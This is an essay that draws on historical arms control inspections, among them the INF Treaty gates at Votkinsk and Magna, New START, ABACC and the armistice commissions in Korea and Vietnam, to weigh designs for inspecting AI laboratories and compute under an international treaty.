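Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* reached a different design by studying 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Two-country treaties used inspectors from the parties themselves 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as two-country treaties. These figures are better evidence of what negotiators chose than of what worked, and a single pair of rivals wrote many of the two-country agreements.

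A hundred states cannot easily all inspect one another, and outsiders find it harder to dismiss a secretariat's findings as political. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new organisation with a permanent monitoring network that would use data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. The organisation would send people to a site when the data look odd or a member asks.

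The inspectorate would have trouble hiring and keeping good people. International weapons inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Inspectors who stayed would know that the companies they inspected might one day hire them for much higher pay. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague limits staff to seven years, which should stop them growing too close to the people they inspect but also means it loses expertise.

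### Why a state may not accuse

Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states seldom demand a special inspection when a great power backs the suspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. In November 2017, weeks after international investigators had blamed Syria for a sarin attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

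A government that accuses another of a violation will probably face retaliation from the violator's patron, and the violator is unlikely to be penalised. Suppose that a penalty would be worth 5 to the accuser and that retaliation would set it back by 1. Accusing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a penalty exceeds 20 per cent, and a patron with a veto can keep that chance close to zero. The accuser might also have to reveal how it found out. If the violator cleaned up before the inspectors arrived, the inspectors would clear it.

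A small country that hosted data centres for an American or Chinese developer would have such a patron, and the neighbours best placed to notice a breach might buy their chips from the same patron. The United States and China need no patron, since each has a veto in the Security Council. But whole-lab inspection has an advantage, because the accuser would be the other great power, which can respond without anyone's permission. Even a great power may hold back, though. Trump said he had not raised the Nvidia affair with Xi when they met. He may have had other reasons for silence, but the two leaders were trying to keep relations stable, and the trade truce they had extended runs only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

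Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation first. The false alarms could be manageable. If the network covered 1,000 large sites and each set off one false alarm a year, the inspectorate would make 1,000 extra visits, a third of the number of verification activities the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out each year. Members would still have to agree on the triggers beforehand, and states would still decide on the penalty, so a patron could protect a violator at that stage.

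### Intelligence services working without consent

National technical means, such as a country's own satellites and sensors, avoid some of these problems because the monitored party cannot choose the monitor or refuse it entry. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, ten clauses forbade interfering with the other side's systems and seven forbade concealment, all in two-country agreements. A treaty on AI could include similar clauses, such as a promise not to disguise a data centre's heat or power supply. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a treaty with many members to protect this kind of monitoring too.

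The two countries would not benefit equally from such clauses. American developers announce many of their data centres, and their staff discuss their work in public, so Chinese intelligence would start with more information than American intelligence. Satellites could find a large site in either country but could not show what was being trained there.

Spies or hackers could learn the size of a training run, but the same methods would also give them access to its secrets. A laboratory that found a foreign intruder in its network could not tell whether the intruder was there to check the logs or steal the weights. Governments would therefore probably agree to protect satellites and power readings but keep treating hackers as thieves.

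## Rival states inspecting each other's missile and nuclear plants

Governments have sometimes let a rival's officers live at the gates of their missile factories, even though they regard that rival's hackers as thieves. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that in the Uppsala University database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, the parties send their own inspectors under 58 of the 61 provisions in two-country agreements. In agreements with more members, a body set up by the treaty inspects in 26 per cent of cases, and an existing organisation does so in 21 per cent.

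Outside bodies conduct 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the database, although they account for only 21 per cent of all the provisions. Chennery and colleagues conclude that credibility matters more when the parties are adversaries. The pattern may also arise because treaties with many members tend to have both a secretariat and a right of challenge. The two published summaries both cover 99 provisions and their percentages agree, but Chennery and colleagues place the provisions in 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues in 33.

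Many agreements have no checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the weapons covered by 128 agreements, signed between 1817 and 2021, have no oversight. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have some of the most thorough checks. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the thoroughness of their checks. START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, came top with 59, followed by its successor New START with 57 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19.

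Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry, since each side had as much reason and ability as the other to demand checks. But the scores measure rights as written in the treaties, and the formula gives more weight to how far inspectors can go than to whether they are independent. A treaty therefore loses few points for relying on a rival's inspectors.

These inspections also have a good record in practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in inspections under those three treaties, while some weaker systems for checking nuclear agreements had missed serious violations. The record would not include breaches that nobody discovered.

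### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the United States had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, and each side's inspectors checked the other's work. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the Americans carried out 851 inspections over thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. The Americans had more to inspect because the Soviet side had declared 133 sites and the American side 31.

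Most of these visits were short, but inspectors stayed long-term at two factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history, reports that from July 1988 up to 30 Americans lived outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah. They watched the exits around the clock and patrolled the fence, but could not enter the plants.

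The Americans had something to look for at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The Soviet inspectors had much less to find, because the United States no longer made anything that resembled a banned missile. The Hercules plant had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987, and the negotiators included it for reciprocity. About 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. The Soviet inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether any large cargo exceeded the size of a Pershing II's first stage.

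Magna was still useful because each government knew the other could retaliate for any obstruction. This gave both a reason to treat inspectors reasonably, even at a plant where they had nothing to hide. Soviet officials at Votkinsk frequently brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders often flew to Magna to see for themselves.

The negotiators accepted that the inspectors would not be neutral. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required them to be citizens of the inspecting country. The host could strike names off the list of proposed inspectors and examine their equipment on arrival. One person from each side signed every measurement. The inspectors wrote a factual report each month, and the host could add comments. Each government then decided for itself whether the other was complying.

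This division of labour limited the damage bias could do. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". But a sceptic and a loyal Soviet officer will read the same length from the same tape measure, and once both have signed, neither government can easily deny it. Outsiders gained less from this, because inspectors could not disclose what they learned without their own government's permission.

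Living side by side also led to lasting friendships and at least half a dozen marriages between the two sides, according to The Moscow Times (2012). Inspectors who had grown fond of their hosts might have given them the benefit of the doubt, but the job left little room for leniency. The Americans also rotated every few weeks and could leave their compound only with an escort and permission requested a day ahead.

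### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

SS-25s left Votkinsk by rail in sealed canisters. These were similar in size and weight to the SS-20's canisters, and the two missiles had similar first stages. Their second stages differed by only 20 centimetres, at 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 for the SS-25. The SS-20 had two stages and carried three warheads, while the SS-25 had three stages and carried one. The two governments agreed on several ways to use these differences to tell the missiles apart.

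| Check | Where | What it showed | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and measuring railcars | Factory gate | Whether a car could hold a banned missile | An SS-25 looked much like an SS-20 |
| Opening canisters | Factory gate | The missile's stages | Eight times a year |
| X-raying canisters | Factory gate | The length and diameter of the stages | Not in use until March 1990 |
| Counting neutrons | Missile bases | One warhead or three | Needed a reference measurement |
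| Satellite photographs | Missile bases | Whether SS-25 bases matched what Moscow had declared | Could not see inside a canister |

The neutron check compared a missile's reading with a reference measurement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured the neutrons coming from both kinds of missile at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. At later inspections, a missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the reference. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened regardless of the readings. Inspectors later used the same detectors under START and New START, according to Sandia Lab News, the newsletter of the American laboratory that designed them.

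Eight openings a year at Votkinsk could have been enough to deter significant cheating. Suppose that 50 missiles left the plant in a year and five were disguised SS-20s. Opening eight canisters at random would have exposed at least one SS-20 about 60 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of a developer tempted to cheat, a 25 per cent chance of a credited report was enough for deterrence, and few people would doubt a report based on an open canister. A single disguised missile among the 50 would have had an 84 per cent chance of getting through, but one extra missile would have been worth little to the Soviet Union.

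### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The American government considered its monitoring at Votkinsk incomplete until it could X-ray the missiles. Its machine, CargoScan, was large enough to hold a railcar and could measure every missile's stages without anyone opening a canister. The Americans declared it ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials disagreed, raising objections about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, safety and joint operating procedures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), the Soviets wanted to be sure the machine photographed only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions.

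The Federation of American Scientists gives the official account of what followed. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar under constant observation in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed it. On the evening of 9 March, the Soviet side said it was taking the railcar away. The American commander asked for the canister to be opened, as the treaty allowed. Inspector Justin Lifflander recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the team shone flashlights inside and saw the three stages expected in an SS-25. Two more missiles left that day after a manual inspection, without an X-ray.

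The American Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the treaty required. By the end of March it was scanning missiles.

According to Lifflander, the Americans declared the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. The administration had a motive to be lenient, because it hoped to sign two more arms treaties that year and feared that conservative critics would use the dispute against the treaties. The critics had a motive to be harsh. The open canister gave the administration good evidence about one of the three missiles but less about the other two.

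The dispute is a small example of the transparency-security trade-off. It was easy to settle because a few lengths and diameters were enough to tell the missiles apart, so the Soviet Union could keep the rest of the design secret. Political will also helped. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds that settling such disputes often depends less on technique than on how committed the parties are to arms control.

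### Missiles that never passed the gate

In the same month, news broke that East Germany had secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type that the INF Treaty banned. Moscow replied that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, so it no longer owned them and did not have to destroy them. American officials were not satisfied. Nearly two years of inspections had not revealed the missiles, because inspectors went to the sites and plants the parties had declared.

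Twenty-four missiles are few compared with the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed, so Baker's finding of no major failure is still defensible. A similar omission could be more serious for AI, because a government could lend chips to an ally for a forbidden training run and might need only one successful run.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, although the ban continued. The American team stayed at Votkinsk under START I. Russia had not used its own right to permanent monitoring under START I, according to the Arms Control Association, presumably because it expected to learn too little to justify the cost.

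From 2013 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it, and meetings of the treaty's joint commission did not settle the dispute. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The evidence came from American intelligence, and Washington published little of it for years. Short-notice inspections might not have found the missile, but they would have given both governments an agreed way to look for it.

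### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and both used all 18 inspections in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They also exchanged 1,800 notifications, for example whenever a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said in the magazine that when Russia declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one a day or so later.

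buzb.uz's *New START expires* (2026) puts the total at more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications. The figure for inspections is plausible, since nine years at the maximum rate would make 324 and the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

The inspections did not resume. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending them because of American travel restrictions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. In November it postponed a meeting of the commission that settled disputes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty the following month. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026)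 blames the "extremely hostile policy" of the Biden administration and problems with how the treaty was working.

In June 2023 the United States stopped admitting Russian inspectors in return, according to the State Department (2023). This was a weak sanction because Russia had already shown it could do without the visits. Russia may also have had less to lose, since Congress debates much of American nuclear planning in public. Reciprocity had encouraged both sides to be good hosts while both wanted to inspect, but once Russia stopped caring about inspections, the United States had little left to withhold.

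Inspectors had been able to choose missiles and check how many warheads each one carried. After inspections stopped, satellites could not replace this check, because they can count silos and submarines but not the warheads on a missile. State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) quotes the American assessment that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. American intelligence could therefore rule out a large breach but not a small one.

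The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump called the offer a "good idea" but that Washington never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

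*The Aftermath* considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory in the near future. It suggests that governments instead cooperate to make their missiles and bombers easier to monitor from space. The INF Treaty had such a provision, under which American satellites photographed SS-25 bases, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). If *The Aftermath* is right, the proposal to place American and Chinese inspectors in each other's AI laboratories has little chance for now, since they would learn much more there than on a visit to a missile base.

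### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests show the difficulty of verification when inspectors have no fixed site to monitor. The seismographs of the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. According to Daley's article in War on the Rocks, Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington demanded seven, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not figures from technical experts.

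A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that the difference between three and seven visits need not have been decisive. Suppose there were 50 doubtful tremors a year, that secret tests caused five of them, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Seven visits would catch at least one test about 55 per cent of the time, and three visits about 28 per cent. Both figures are above the 25 per cent that deterred the developer in the earlier example, so even three visits might have deterred a series of tests. If only one of the 50 tremors was a test, the chances would drop to 14 and 6 per cent, too low to deter it. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would have done better in both cases.

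The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the visits would have allowed spying. An inspector investigating a tremor might need to go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union, perhaps close to a military base. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted 30 permanent inspectors at Votkinsk and the opening of eight canisters a year, but these inspectors stayed at the perimeter of one plant and checked one product. The better design doesn't fully explain why the Soviet Union accepted, because Gorbachev also wanted an agreement more than his predecessors had.

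A secret training run is harder to identify than a missile in a railcar. It could be in any data centre, and its traces resemble those of permitted work, much as an underground nuclear test can resemble an earthquake. Inspectors can't catch the finished model by watching a gate, because it can leave through a network cable. Computer chips are closer to missiles because inspectors can count them. The best AI equivalent of Votkinsk, the Soviet missile plant whose gate American inspectors monitored, might therefore be the exit of a chip factory. But AI chips are easier to smuggle, since they fit in a suitcase and an SS-20 missile needed a special railcar.

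Reciprocal inspection would work best for quantities that both sides can measure and formally confirm, such as the number of chips at a site or the power it draws. It would work less well for the purpose of an experiment, which can't be measured in the same way. Baker suggests starting with a limited system and expanding it once governments have learned what they can tolerate, as Washington and Moscow did when they inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

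### Argentina and Brazil

The American and Soviet inspectors worked for adversaries, whereas Argentina and Brazil were rivals that had begun to cooperate. Both had developed ways of enriching uranium outside international inspection, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

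ABACC reports that in 2025 it had 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras and carried out 119 inspections at the 75 facilities it covers, or about one and a half per facility. Some inspections are random, with little or no notice, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

The inspectors' work is mostly bookkeeping. A plant declares how much nuclear material it has received, used and shipped, and the inspectors weigh and sample the material to check those figures. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. In 2025 the agency was responsible for 4,780 "significant quantities" of material, each roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors from both countries can measure the material, as they could the missiles at Votkinsk, so an accusation of a shortfall does not rest on the accuser's word alone.

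Critics worry that two neighbours might excuse each other. Each country's inspectors know that the other's will soon visit their own plants, so they could tacitly agree to be lenient, as could two AI laboratories testing each other. An accusation would also endanger the nuclear cooperation that both governments want to continue. Both have long declined to sign the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider powers to look for undeclared activity. ABACC has never publicly accused either country of diverting material, but that would be expected whether both were honest or both were lenient.

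The IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions, under an agreement that the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991. This requires constant coordination, and ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an intense schedule of meetings with the IAEA and the national authorities. Because the IAEA has no stake in protecting either country, its finding that the nuclear material is accounted for is stronger evidence than the two countries' agreement with each other.

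Mutual inspection is less help against a hidden plant. The IAEA's standard inspections, without the Additional Protocol, concentrate on declared sites, and Baker notes that they repeatedly failed to detect secret ones in other countries. Argentina and Brazil therefore have two sets of inspectors checking their declared plants closely, but much weaker protection against undeclared ones. A neighbour might hear rumours of a secret plant before the IAEA did, but it would have to be willing to pass them on.

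### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactors and, at much higher levels, for bombs. Brazil had put panels around the machines and would not let IAEA inspectors look behind them, saying it had to protect its own technology. Some American critics suspected that the panels hid a foreign design. Others feared that Iran would demand the same treatment.

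By the end of the year Brazil and the IAEA had compromised. Inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves. They could still compare the amount of uranium going in with the amounts coming out as product and waste, take samples to check the enrichment level, and look for extra pipes that might divert material. As with CargoScan, the inspectors needed to see only part of what the host wanted to hide.

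The public pressure on Brazil came mainly from the IAEA and Washington. If Argentina had objections, it did not press them in public. Argentine inspectors may have been satisfied with what they could already check, or Argentina may have wanted to protect its own enrichment technology from the same demands. An observer relying only on ABACC could not have told which. The IAEA's insistence gave outsiders more reason to believe the result and let Brazil answer the charge that a friendly neighbour had cleared it.

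Allied countries that agreed to inspect each other's AI data centres would face the same suspicion, so they would need a second inspector that was independent of both and collected its own evidence. ABACC and the IAEA share some equipment to save money, so plant operators who learned to fool a shared camera would deceive both agencies.

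## Armistice commissions staffed by each side's friends

Argentina and Brazil had the IAEA to check their joint agency. Armies that stop fighting seldom have an outsider that both sides trust, because each suspects most candidates of favouring the other. In Korea and Vietnam, negotiators instead put some friends of each side on supervisory commissions and hoped their biases would cancel out.

### Two against two in Korea

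The Korean armistice of July 1953 let each side rotate its troops and replace worn-out weapons one for one, but not add more. New arms could enter only through five named places on each side, where a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to inspect the traffic. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, and the North Koreans and Chinese nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet satellites. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose forces had not fought in Korea, regardless of its sympathies.

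The commission's chair rotated among its members, and nobody had a casting vote. Under the armistice text reproduced by the University of Southern California, the commission could act whenever equal numbers from the two pairs were present, and each pair supplied half of every inspection team. An officer who disagreed with their team could file a separate report, but it counted as "information only". The commission was in effect the panel from the earlier example in which a friend and a rival had to agree, which caught only 19 per cent of breaches.

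*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how little the teams saw in the North. They had to announce each check two hours ahead and could not see original documents. At Manpo, they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched the declaration exactly. When Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, joined some thirty people to inspect the railway station at Sinuiju, they found many boxes of apples.

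Ten mobile teams could investigate suspected breaches elsewhere, and the commission had used four by the end of 1953. On 12 October the UN Command asked for one to go to Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea was hiding jet fighters smuggled in after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members argued that a side could refuse such a visit, then challenged the wording of the request. When a team finally went, it found no shipping containers, and the dispute was then over whether the fighters had been there since the war. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks proposed a joint report saying the aircraft dated from the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign it, so the commission reported nothing.

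Grafström found the UN Command careless in its reports on weapons, and from April 1954 the Command restricted inspections much as the North did. Still, its senior officer, General Robert Gard, claimed in 1956 that it had submitted 1,969 reports on weapons while the North had submitted 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. The American scholar Fred Iklé called the commission "worse than useless" for Washington, because it could not stop the North's build-up but inhibited the American response. A monitor that sees more of one side than the other can leave the more open side worse off than having no monitor.

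The United States pressed Sweden and Switzerland to withdraw, but they felt unable to act if they appeared to be under duress, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*. Poland and Czechoslovakia had shown no such independence from their sponsors. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the inspections on its own authority. The North offered to accept a temporary withdrawal of the teams if it could still send periodic inspections to the south, as Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea* records, but Gard refused. All the teams had left their posts by 12 June. A year later the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, which allowed it to bring in nuclear-capable missiles.

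The commission survived, and both sides came to value it as a sign that the armistice still held. In 1957 the Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted to condemn the American decision to rearm. The Swedes and Swiss blocked this, arguing that it was outside the commission's mandate, and a Swedish officer thought this was partly why South Korean commanders began to appreciate them. North Korea sent the Czechoslovak delegation home in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, after communism had fallen in both countries and they were no longer its friends.

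### A chair with a casting vote in Vietnam

The commission that supervised the 1954 ceasefire between France and the Vietnamese communists had three members: communist Poland, anti-communist Canada and neutral India, which chaired it. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1954), it could adopt recommendations by majority, but its decisions on violations that might restart the war, such as an army entering the other side's zone, had to be unanimous. If the members disagreed about such a violation, the commission had to send majority and minority reports to the governments that had negotiated the ceasefire, so one member could prevent a unanimous finding but could not keep the others' findings from those governments.

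Fixed teams worked at fourteen sites. Mobile teams could move freely along the frontiers, the coast and the line between North and South, but they needed the local command's consent to go further. The teams' first big task was to protect civilians who wanted to change zones. By the commission's count, 892,876 people went south and 4,269 went north, so most of the complaints concerned the North.

*The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam* (Słowiak, 2019) uses Polish archives to reconstruct several cases. In late November 1954, a mobile team visited Phat Diem, a Catholic district in the North. Over three days, more than 500 people told the team they wanted to leave, but the team reported little wrong. A Canadian officer on the team attached a dissent. He had seen officials walk ahead of the team and hold people back, and guards push a nun back into a building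 as she tried to approach. A hostile crowd kept appearing, and he recognised the same young man in it several times, wearing different clothes.

The Polish delegates were at least as watchful as the Canadians, because they had to spot trouble before the others did. Their reports to Warsaw describe how they used this early warning. When France asked the commission to protect 4,000 of its former irregular soldiers under attack in the North, the Poles stalled by "multiplying doubts about particular facts" until the northern army had time to wipe the group out. This evidence is unusually strong because the Poles were describing their tactics to their own superiors.

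The commission's presence sometimes helped. In October 1954, after one of its teams intervened at Phat Diem, the local authorities took 8,268 people by boat to the French evacuation zone. But the northern government could keep the teams away. It delayed a visit to the town of Ba Lang until 3 January 1955, then held the team under guard about 40 kilometres away until troops had crushed the resistance in the town and arrested more than 200 people.

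### The report of June 1962

On 2 June 1962, after eight years, the commission officially blamed the North for the first time for intervening in the South. According to the British government's summary in Hansard (1962), the record of Parliament, India and Canada found it proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that the northern army had broken four articles of the ceasefire in specific instances by sending men and weapons south to attack the southern government. The commission also found that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting increased American military aid. The South, too, had been obstructing the commission's monitors. A question in Hansard cites the commission's complaint that it had been unable to inspect in the South since December 1961.

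Poland dissented from the report, and India wrote a rebuttal the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Britain and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the group of governments that received the report, and each used it to support its own friends. Britain published it without waiting for Moscow and called the North's actions the root cause of the trouble. In its reply, recorded in Hansard, the Soviet Union accepted only the parts all three members had agreed on, backed Poland on the rest and demanded that American forces leave.

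Calvert's argument implies that readers could learn almost nothing from Poland's dissent, because Poland would probably have dissented whatever the evidence. They could learn much more from India's vote against the North and from Canada's willingness to find against the United States and its ally. A 1965 Canadian memorandum, quoted in the University of Toronto's *Repurposing the Commission*, says that in most of the cases against the South and the Americans the facts were clear and undisputed, so Canada had "in all honesty" to support the findings.

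Canada was still a partisan. In 1964 its chief delegate, Blair Seaborn, secretly carried American warnings to Hanoi, as the University of Toronto's *Seaborn First Mission* recounts. When the sister commission in Cambodia examined fragments of American rockets that had hit a village, the Canadian member remarked for the record that a grenade among them looked "unusually rusty", according to Time. Historians disagree about whether Canada used its seat to help American policy or to moderate it, a dispute that *Six Months in Hanoi* outlines. Another reason for staying, according to the 1965 memorandum, was that a country on the commission could more easily refuse to send troops.

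### When the chair decides

Majority voting can cancel out opposite biases. Suppose the friend, the rival and the neutral monitor from the earlier example sit together, make independent errors and need two votes to accuse. They would report about 81 per cent of breaches and falsely accuse 2.4 per cent of compliant states, both better than the neutral monitor alone. After an alarm, the chance of a breach would be 79 per cent.

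However, the friend and the rival would disagree in 77 per cent of real breaches, so the neutral member would decide. If that member became as reluctant to accuse as the friend, the panel would report only 34 per cent of breaches. Sherwood Lett, the first head of the Canadian delegation in Vietnam, recognised this problem when he wrote home in December 1954 that he could predict the Poles' moves quite easily and was more concerned about the Indians.

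Both sides therefore courted or blamed India. Warsaw told its delegates not to antagonise the Indians. After 1962 Canadian officials pressed India to complete a legal report detailing the proof of the North's intervention, and grew exasperated by its delays. The Wilson Center's *Ciphergram No. 7237* (1963), a Polish telegram from May, records that Polish diplomats and northern leaders agreed to keep "not activating" the commission. Yet that November, Chodorek (1963), a Polish official in Hanoi, recorded a northern official's complaint that the commission took American orders through its Indian delegate. Complaints from both sides do not prove that India was impartial, since it may have preferred to avoid trouble. In 1972, after India upgraded its relations with Hanoi, South Vietnam refused to renew the Indian delegates' visas, and the commission moved its headquarters north.

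### Khrushchev's three-part council

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought nobody could be trusted with a casting vote. In September 1960, angry at how Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had handled the civil war in the Congo, he asked the United Nations to replace the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries. In March 1961 Soviet negotiators demanded the same arrangement for the body that would monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They had previously accepted a single neutral administrator, but now wanted a council of three who could act only by agreement. Critics called it the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

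Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral people. In an Oxford lecture that May, Hammarskjöld replied that officials do have sympathies but can still follow the rules of their office and answer for their conduct, as judges do. The American and British negotiators had a more practical objection. An administrator would hire the staff, run the monitoring stations and decide which tremors were suspicious enough to inspect on site. If the Soviet member had to agree to each step, Moscow could hold up an inquiry into its own tests.

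The Soviet government replied that any inspection within the agreed yearly quota would go ahead at the other side's request, without a vote. This met part of the objection and would have prevented a delay like the one at Uiju, but it would not have stopped the Soviet member from blocking appointments or disputing the data that inspectors needed to choose a site. The two sides also disagreed about the quota's size, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing. The 1963 treaty avoided the need for a control body by banning only the tests that each country could detect for itself.

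Each side had some reason for its fear. The Americans had already watched Poland and Czechoslovakia act as "neutrals" in Korea, and Khrushchev saw a United Nations secretariat with many Western officials in senior posts. A monitored state that expects an unfair verdict will refuse to admit the monitor, however impartial the monitor is. Giving the state a veto secures its consent, but also lets it block the findings it most wants to avoid.

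### Unanimity in 1973

The Paris agreement of January 1973, which ended the American war in Vietnam, repeated the Korean arrangement but required unanimity. Canada and Indonesia sat with Hungary and Poland on the new commission. If the four disagreed, they could send their separate views to the warring parties, but these did not count as commission reports.

The commission had 1,160 staff, and the Government of Canada's *International Commission of Control and Supervision Vietnam (ICCS)* credits it with arranging the release and exchange of more than 32,000 prisoners. The warring parties wanted their own people back, so the rule did little harm to that work. Monitoring the ceasefire went much worse. The teams rarely got into communist-held areas, and in April a missile brought down one of their helicopters, killing all nine people aboard. According to Valour Canada's *Vietnam Ceasefire Enforcement*,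 one Canadian officer later said he did two weeks of work in his six months there, and could have done it in four days at home.

Canadian officers interviewed captured northern soldiers and concluded that Hanoi was still sending troops south. The Polish and Hungarian delegations would not endorse the finding, but Canada published its views anyway. It had reserved the right to leave, and in May 1973 its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, announced that it would. He said, according to Reuters' *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal* (1973), that observers could only hope the two sides were genuine about peace. The Canadians left by the end of July, and Iran took their place. North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975.

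In *Between Frustration and Success*, Turcotte and MacFarlane (2025) judge the commission a partial success because it helped Canada's ally, the United States. It gave the Americans an orderly exit and the return of their prisoners, so by that standard a commission can succeed without deterring any breaches.

### Ukraine from 2014

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine, and decides by consensus. In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, all of them agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. The mission grew to several hundred monitors from more than forty countries, including Russia. In 2015 it dismissed a Russian monitor who had reportedly claimed, while drunk, to work for Russian military intelligence.

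Unlike the earlier commissions, the mission published daily reports without a vote by member states. In 2017 it recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine. The reports described what monitors saw or recorded on camera but generally did not say who was responsible, so Russia could keep denying that it was supplying the separatists. In August 2018, for instance, one of the mission's drones filmed trucks crossing the border with Russia at night on a dirt track with no border post.

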